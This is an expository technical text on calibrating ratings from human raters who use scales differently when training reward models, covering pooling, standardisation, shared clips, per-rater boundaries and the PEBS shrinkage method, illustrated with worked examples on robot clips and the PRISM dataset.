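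*From Scores to Preferences* (2026) offers some evidence from speech research for using pairs rather than raw scores. It converted quality scores for recorded speech into preferences, and models trained to predict the scores generally did worse than those trained on the preferences. All the reward models struggled with pairs whose scores were very close. However, the paper tested speech rather than robot clips, and predicting a score directly differs from fitting boundaries, which is what RbRL does.

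Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with methods that learn from comparisons, but gave those methods one comparison for each rating that R4 received. They didn't train any comparison-based method on the thousands of pairs that the same ratings imply. R4's advantage over those methods could therefore come from its loss or from having more comparisons. Training two models per participant on the ratings released from the user study, one with R4 and one on the pairs implied by the same 100 labels, would test this directly.

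## Combining raters who use the scale differently

One person can label only a limited number of clips, which is a reason to train a single reward model on several people's labels. Kharyal and colleagues didn't test this in their user study, because they trained a separate model for each participant. The simplest approach is to pool the labels, treating them as though everyone used the scale the same way. Pooling can produce badly wrong rankings even if no rater makes a mistake.

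Suppose four clips have qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8. A lenient rater watches the two worst and labels them 3 and 4. A harsh rater watches the two best and labels them 2 and 3. Of the four pairs with one clip from each rater, the pooled labels tie the worst clip with the best and rank the other three pairs backwards, including putting the clip of quality 4 above the clip of quality 8.

Standardising each rater's labels, by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation, does not fix the problem. Both raters' labels become −1 and +1, which wrongly makes the clips of quality 4 and 8 equal and still puts quality 4 above quality 6.

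| Clip quality | Rater | Label | Standardised | Percentile within the rater | Shifted using a shared clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lenient | 3 | −1 | 25 | 3 |
| 4 | Lenient | 4 | +1 | 75 | 4 |
| 6 | Harsh | 2 | −1 | 25 | 5 |
| 8 | Harsh | 3 | +1 | 75 | 6 |

### What the labels leave open

Pooling the labels is correct if the raters use the same scale and one of them saw better clips. Standardising is correct if they saw equally good clips and one rater is stricter by a class. Neither method is correct in the example, and no calculation on the four labels can tell these three situations apart.

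A clip that both raters label makes it possible to align their scales. Suppose the harsh rater also watches the clip of quality 4, which the lenient rater gave a 4, and gives it a 1. The harsh rater's label is three classes lower. Adding 3 to the harsh rater's other labels gives 5 and 6, which puts all four clips in the right order.

One shared clip is enough to align two raters only if they differ by a constant shift and neither makes errors. If one of them also stretches the scale, the analyst needs at least two shared clips of different quality. Random errors increase the number needed. If the errors in each rater's labels have a standard deviation of 0.6 classes, 30 shared clips give the shift a standard error of about 0.15 classes.

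The raters don't all have to share the same clips. If Ann shares 30 clips with Ben, and Ben shares another 30 with Cara, an analyst can link Ann to Cara through Ben. That link includes the error from both comparisons, so its standard error is about 0.22 classes.

If raters have no clips in common, the analyst has to assume that they saw clips of similar average quality. Random assignment is the best justification for this assumption. If two raters each get 100 clips at random, the average quality of their sets typically differs by only about 0.14 standard deviations of clip quality, so a large gap between their average labels must come mostly from differences between the raters. With two clips each, the typical difference is one standard deviation. The assumption fails if one person rated clips from early in training and another rated later ones. It also fails for PRISM, where people scored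 answers from their own conversations.

A reward model can sometimes link two raters' scales even if they labelled no clips in common. It scores clips from their states and actions, so two nearly identical clips labelled by different people work much like one clip labelled by both. If the clips are less alike, the link depends on an assumption about the reward function, such as that ending closer to the target is always better.

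### Standardising and matching quantiles

Standardising requires each rater's clips to have the same average quality and the same spread. It also requires the raters to differ only by a shift and a stretch, which may be false even if they saw the same clips. Rater A and Rater B, from the section on histograms, put the same 100 clips in the same order, but most of Rater A's labels are at the bottom of the scale. After standardising, Rater A's 0 becomes −1.01 and Rater B's 3 becomes −0.96, so a clip that Rater A labelled 0 ranks just below one that Rater B labelled 3. Yet 18 of the 38 clips that Rater A labelled 0 are better than every clip that Rater B labelled 3.

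Matching quantiles avoids this problem. It uses cumulative shares, as in the section on histograms, to replace each label with the midpoint of the percentile range its class covers, which is 19 for Rater A's class 0 and 15 for Rater B's class 3. The method works with any number of classes and any spacing between boundaries, so it suits the R4 dataset, where raters chose their own scales.

However, the method assumes that the whole distribution of quality is the same for every rater, so it fails in the opening example in the same way as standardising does.

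Both methods can remove differences in quality that a policy needs to learn from. If one person rates clips from the first half of training and another rates clips from the second half, the methods give the average early clip about the same value as the average late clip. The adjusted labels then contain no sign that the policy improved between the two halves. It is safer to calculate the adjustment from clips that both people rated and then apply it to the rest.

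Normalising scores can also do harm when each rater has scored only a few items. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, programme chair of the ICML machine learning conference in 2012, who experimented with normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". A reviewer handles only a few papers, so a low average may just mean that the papers were weak.

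### Pairs formed within a rater

Converting labels into pairs, as described in the previous section, avoids comparing raters' scales if the same rater labeled both clips in every pair. In the opening example, this gives two comparisons, 4 above 2 and 8 above 6, and both are correct. However, it doesn't compare any clip in one pair with a clip in the other.

Shared clips connect raters who use the scale differently. In the six-clip example from the first section, the two raters' labels together distinguish 13 of the 15 pairs, more than either rater's labels do alone, because each rater gives different labels to some clips that the other labels the same.

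The method assumes that the raters agree about the order. When they don't, fitting the comparison formula produces a compromise between their preferences. If 70 per cent of raters prefer clip A to clip B, the best-fitting difference in predicted return is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, however strongly each rater feels.

People who label more clips can also dominate the result, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of labels. Someone who rates 200 clips produces about four times as many pairs as someone who rates 100. Giving each rater the same total weight corrects for this. In R4, each draw should contain clips from only one rater, because mixing raters means comparing their labels directly, which brings back the pooling problem.

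### A shift and a stretch for each rater

Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, developed a statistical model for surveys in which some people use only the middle of the scale and others only one end. The documentation of *rscaleUsage* sets out its equations. Respondent i has an unobserved answer to question j:

y(i, j) = μ(j) + τ(i) + σ(i) × z(i, j).

Here μ(j) is the average answer to question j, τ(i) is respondent i's shift, σ(i) is their stretch, and z(i, j) is what is particular to their view of that question. A set of boundaries shared by all respondents then turns y into a class. The gaps between boundaries may widen or narrow steadily along the scale.

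Adding 5 to everyone's shift and subtracting 5 from every question's average would leave all the answers unchanged. The model rules this out by assuming that shifts average zero across the population. It also assumes that the shifts and stretches follow a common distribution, which keeps the estimates for people with unusual answers from becoming too extreme.

Rossi and colleagues applied the model to a customer satisfaction survey. The adjustment greatly changed the estimated correlations between questions, and the adjusted ratings were more closely related to what customers bought. The link with purchases supports the adjustment because purchases don't depend on how anyone uses a rating scale. Raters could provide a similar check by directly comparing a few clips that different raters labelled.

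The model needs a change before it suits clips. The stretch σ(i) multiplies only the personal part of the answer, not the average μ(j). A rater who squeezes everything into the middle of the scale gives bad clips higher labels than other people do and good clips lower ones, but a small σ(i) would only keep that rater close to everyone else's averages. This may matter little in a survey whose questions have similar average answers. Robot clips range from immediate falls to steady hopping, so most of the variation is in μ(j). Letting the stretch multiply the quality of the clip as well would fix this:

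y(i, j) = τ(i) + σ(i) × (quality of clip j + error).

### Class boundaries for each rater

A model that only shifts and stretches the scale for each rater can't describe a rater who has one unusually wide class. A more flexible model sets every class boundary separately for each rater.

Betancourt (2024), in *Bae's Theorem*, analysed 2,415 ratings that 100 Netflix customers gave to 200 films. He first fitted a model in which each film had its own appeal and all customers shared the same boundaries between star ratings. The model reproduced the overall histogram of ratings well, but not the histograms of individual customers. Customers' average ratings differed more from one another than the model predicted, and each customer's own ratings varied less. A good fit to the overall histogram therefore doesn't show that raters share a scale.

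Betancourt then gave each customer separate boundaries. The average customer had supplied only about 24 ratings, so he had little data to estimate some of the boundaries. He next used hierarchical models, which assume that customers' boundaries come from a common population, so that other customers' ratings help estimate the boundaries of a customer with few ratings.

*Intelligent Hybrid Man-Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2013) gives each person who rates translations their own boundaries between the ratings 0, 1 and 2. Each boundary has a prior, a distribution describing where it probably lies before any ratings come in. The paper suggests using the fitted boundaries to discard ratings that are extreme for that person. This would be risky for robot clips, because a person's one extreme rating may be for the only excellent clip.

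Giving each rater separate boundaries brings back the ambiguity of the opening example. If two people rated different clips, raising the estimated quality of one person's clips and that person's boundaries by the same amount leaves every label as likely as before. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) uses the same boundaries for everyone to avoid this. A clip rated by both people also prevents it, because any change to that clip's estimated quality applies to both raters.

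Combining raters is also harder when their scales have different lengths. On a five-class scale, the third boundary separates middling clips from good ones, but on a 12-class scale it may separate terrible clips from bad ones. A hierarchical model for the R4 data would therefore have to base its priors on something other than the boundary's number, such as the share of clips that fall below it.

### Scores with arbitrary scales

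All of these corrections either assume limits on how raters can differ or avoid comparing their scores. Wang and Shah ask what we can learn from scores if we assume only that each person gives a higher score to a better item. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. A method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better, because neither reviewer scored both.

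Choosing the item with the higher score can be no better than guessing. Suppose two items with values between 0 and 1 are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one item each. One reviewer reports the true value, and the other adds 1. The second reviewer's score is always higher, so this rule always picks that reviewer's item and is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing for every possible pair of scales. Comparing average or median scores doesn't always beat guessing either, however many reviewers there are.

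A rule that includes some randomness does. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2,

where d is the gap between the scores and w is a function that rises with the gap, such as d/(1 + d).

Suppose the two items are worth 0.2 and 0.8. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, it scores 1.8 and the other scores 0.2, and the rule picks the better item 81 per cent of the time. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, it scores 1.2 and the better one scores 0.8, and the rule picks the better item 36 per cent of the time. The average is 58 per cent. The rule works because the gap between the scores is wider when the generous reviewer has the better item.

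Wang and Shah's rule is often only slightly better than guessing. For items worth 0.50 and 0.51, it is right 50.1 per cent of the time on average. In simulations with random item values, it was right about 55 per cent of the time when one reviewer added 1 to the true values. When both reviewers reported the true values, it was right only a little over 60 per cent of the time, while always choosing the higher score would have been right every time.

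The result shows that miscalibrated scores contain some information beyond rankings, but it offers little practical help with reward learning. It depends on random assignment and on scores that always rise with quality, whereas a rating scale gives many different clips the same label. Wang and Shah also have careful work such as peer review in mind, but rating 14 clips a minute is closer to a quick task, where people's scores may be inconsistent with their own rankings.

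### Shrinking each rater's line towards the average

PEBS, the method in Raj's paper, gives each rater a slope and an offset but limits how far both can depart from the average when the rater has given few scores. Raj's is a single-author workshop paper, so its results need independent confirmation.

The method has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences. For PRISM, Raj used a language model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.
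2. For each rater, fit the line score = α × (reward model's output) + β.
3. Estimate how much the true slopes and offsets vary between people. The fitted values vary too much because each contains sampling error, so the method subtracts the average error variance.
4. Move each rater's slope and offset towards the population average.

The name for the last step is empirical Bayes shrinkage. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

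ω = T / (T + V),

where T is the variance of the true values across people and V is the error variance of this rater's estimate. The population average gets the remaining weight, 1 − ω.

For the offsets in PRISM, T is 115.7. Individual scores have a scatter of 23.5 points, so the error variance V of an offset based on n scores is 23.5²/n. With ten scores, V is 55.2 and ω is 115.7/(115.7 + 55.2), or 0.68. If a person's ten scores average 80 and the population average is 60, the shrunk offset is about 74.

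For the slopes, T is 26.2, and V also depends on how much the reward model's output varies among the answers that the person scored. If that variance is 1, a slope based on ten scores has a weight of 0.32. A fitted slope of 15 would then shrink to about 8 if the population average were 5. For an answer one unit above this person's average, the shrunk line predicts a score of 82, compared with 95 for the person's unshrunk line and 65 for the population's line.

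PRISM participants supplied between 6 and 144 scores each, so the weights vary widely:

| Scores from one person | Weight on own offset | Weight on own slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 144 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

### The gain on PRISM

Raj tested how well each method predicts scores it wasn't fitted to, from the same 1,394 people. The measure is root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores), in points on the 0–100 scale.

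| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

The full method reduces the error by 8.58 per cent compared with using one line for everyone. Most of this reduction comes from giving each person a separate line, and shrinkage contributes 0.4 percentage points. Shrinkage matters more for people with few scores. Unshrunk lines need about 20 scores from a person to match the shared line, whereas shrunk lines do better than the shared line with five or more. With about three scores, shrunk lines also do worse than the shared line.

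Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the answer the person preferred, is 0.6834 both with one shared line and with the shrunk lines. Accuracy doesn't change because both answers in a pair go through the same person's line, α × score + β, which preserves their order whenever the slope α is positive. One of the 1,394 shrunk slopes was slightly negative, but this made no difference to the measured accuracy.

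For the same reason, PEBS can't help a system choose the best of several answers for one person. It can help only where the size of the scores matters. In a test on PRISM, Raj trained one language model against the original reward and another against the corrected one. The original reward collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, but the corrected reward did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one experiment.

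Raj also shuffled the reward model's outputs so that they contained no information about the answers. Correcting and shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46 per cent, even with the shuffled outputs. Adding the slopes reduces it by about one more percentage point, but only with the real outputs. Most of the improvement on PRISM therefore comes from knowing each person's average score.

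Some of what looks like a rater's leniency may come from the conversation being rated. The test above can put scores from the same conversation in both the fitting data and the test data. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell from 8.58 to 5.88 per cent. P-GenRM, which groups users by learned prototypes, achieved 8.13 per cent under that stricter test, but it needs extra computation for each prediction.

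On PluriHarms, the dataset of harmfulness ratings, correcting only the offsets increased the error, as did correcting only the slopes, but correcting both reduced it by 9.66 per cent. Raj concludes that both corrections are necessary. But the paper's formula for predicting the gain adds the contributions of the slopes and offsets, which makes this pattern of errors hard to explain.

### Where PEBS fails

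The method failed badly with some other language models. For this test, Raj used HelpSteer2 and treated its five rated qualities as five raters. He trained reward models to predict coherence and measured how much PEBS reduced their error.

| Base model | Change in error after training on coherence | Change in error after training on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | −42% | −43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | −20% | −42% |
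| Yi-1.5-34B | +110% | −43% |
| Llama-3-8B | +171% | −43% |

With Llama-3-8B, the error almost tripled. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was too uncertain to count as a success. When Raj trained the models on verbosity instead, PEBS improved the coherence predictions of all four, so the base model alone doesn't explain the failures. The predictions of the two models that failed were unusually close together, which makes the slope of a line fitted to them unreliable, though Raj doesn't claim this caused the failures.

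The test used five qualities of an answer rather than five people, so it is only indirect evidence about raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models Raj tried, including one based on a smaller Llama model. Still, anyone using the method should check the spread of the reward model's outputs and test the fitted lines on held-out ratings.

Raj found that PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1 per cent of individual raters. PEBS shrinks estimates most towards the average for people with few ratings, so a minority group that supplied little data could lose much of what makes its ratings distinctive. Raj recommends checking such groups separately when their views matter to the decision.

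### Using fitted lines to combine raters

PEBS predicts a person's scores from a finished reward model. To put several people's scores on one scale, an analyst would have to use the lines in reverse:

common score = (person's score − β) / α.

Suppose a reward model's output already equals the quality of each clip in the opening example. The harsh rater's line is 0.5 × quality − 1, and the lenient rater's is 0.5 × quality + 2. Solving for quality converts the harsh rater's 3 to (3 + 1)/0.5 = 8 and the lenient rater's 4 to (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4, which match the clips' actual qualities.

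Centring the reward model's outputs separately for each person, as Raj does, can spoil this because it removes any difference in average quality between the sets that people rated. The harsh rater's 3 and the lenient rater's 4 would again come out equal, so the analyst should leave the outputs uncentred for this purpose.

The reward model also has to rank clips from different raters correctly before anyone fits the lines, and a model trained on pooled labels may not. It is safer to train the model first on pairs of items rated by the same person, like the preference pairs in PRISM.

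Dividing a person's scores by a small slope magnifies the random error in them. If the slope is 0.5 points per unit of reward, a 10-point error in the score becomes an error of 20 units of reward. Shrinking the slopes toward a common value reduces this danger. An analyst with few ratings per person may do better to correct only the offsets.

### When calibration removes a difference in values

Corrections for scale use can also erase real disagreements. Suppose two people score the same two clips from 0 to 100:

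| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Average of the raw scores | 65 | 35 |
| Average of the standardised scores | 0 | 0 |

Clip A has the higher raw average, but standardising the scores produces a tie. If Person 1 always uses the ends of the scale, the tie is fairer, because a scoring habit shouldn't give someone extra influence. If Person 1 thinks the movement in clip B is dangerous and Person 2 has only a mild preference, standardising discards the most important information in the table. Two scores from each person aren't enough to tell which is true. Their scores for other clips may help, because a person who gives 90s and 10s even to clips that barely differ is probably using the ends of the scale out of habit.

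Offsets raise the same problem. A person may give every Hopper clip a low rating because they are strict, or because they believe none of the robots move acceptably. Subtracting the person's average rating treats both cases alike. It preserves the order of the clips but discards any judgement that all of them are bad.

The slopes are especially doubtful as a measure of scale use. Raj reports that most of the variation in PRISM's slopes comes from differences in values rather than random noise in people's ratings. If someone's slope is small because of their values, shrinking it towards the average makes the model predict preferences that the person doesn't have.

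Analysts have to judge which differences between raters to keep, because no formula can decide this for them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field's statistical problems, argue that the central challenge is choosing whether to estimate an average over everyone, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise that holds up when people disagree. They regard the variation between users in PRISM as something to study rather than a nuisance to remove. An average may be good enough for a robot that has to reach a target, but it may represent hardly anyone when the judgements are about harm.

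### Models of rater reliability

Another family of models corrects for how consistently people follow a shared reward. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the usual version for comparisons, which gives each person a reliability β. The probability of preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B)))).

This β is unrelated to the offset in PEBS. If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, a person with β = 2 chooses A 88 per cent of the time, a person with β = 0.5 does so 62 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 0 does so half the time. During training, the choices of people with a low β have less influence on the reward.

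A reliability model therefore changes how much weight each label gets, which doesn't help in the opening example, where both raters are perfectly consistent and differ only in strictness. Calibration can correct for that difference because it changes how each label is interpreted, but it can't make random labels useful.

A single number per person is also crude, because a person's reliability may vary with the kind of question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) replaces this number with a function of the rater's context, which can include age and gender, and learns that function together with the reward. The method has to fix part of the function in advance, because otherwise doubling everyone's reliability and halving all the rewards would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

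In their model, reliability can fall to zero or below, which they interpret as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. At β = −1, a person chooses the better answer only 27 per cent of the time, so the model counts a choice of A as evidence that B is better. This makes sense for someone who deliberately gives wrong answers, but a person with different values may also keep choosing answers that the shared reward ranks lower. If reliability depends on age or gender, the model could discount or even reverse the preferences of a group that consistently wants something else.

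Models for ratings can also treat strict or lenient raters as unreliable. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* assumes that each rating is either a noisy judgement, with more noise for some annotators than for others, or "spam" unrelated to the item. It also assumes that all annotators share the same boundaries between classes. A lenient person who labels every clip one class too high may order the clips perfectly, but the model can only treat the difference as noise or spam. Correcting for scale use before estimating reliability reduces the problem.

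Repeated ratings can measure consistency without assuming that everyone has the same values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends starting with cases on which any attentive person should agree, such as obviously wrong or off-topic answers. The researcher asks people to rate these twice and records the difference between each person's two scores. The cutoff for inconsistency is 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference. If the average is 6 points and the standard deviation is 5, the cutoff is between 13.5 and 16 points. A person whose differences on other items stay below the cutoff, but who often disagrees with the shared reward, probably has different values, and lowering their weight would be a mistake.

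### Testing a correction

Different corrections can rank the same clips differently, and the original labels may not show which ranking is right. The analyst can find out by collecting a small number of new comparisons. The analyst finds pairs of clips from different raters that two corrections put in opposite orders, such as the clips of quality 4 and 8 in the opening example, and asks people which clip is better.

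At the speed White and colleagues measured, one person can make 25 comparisons in about three minutes. If one of the two corrections is right for 80 per cent of these pairs, the chance that most of the 25 answers favour the other is well below 1 per cent. Several people should answer the same questions. If they consistently disagree, the raters probably value different things, and a single ranking can't represent them all.
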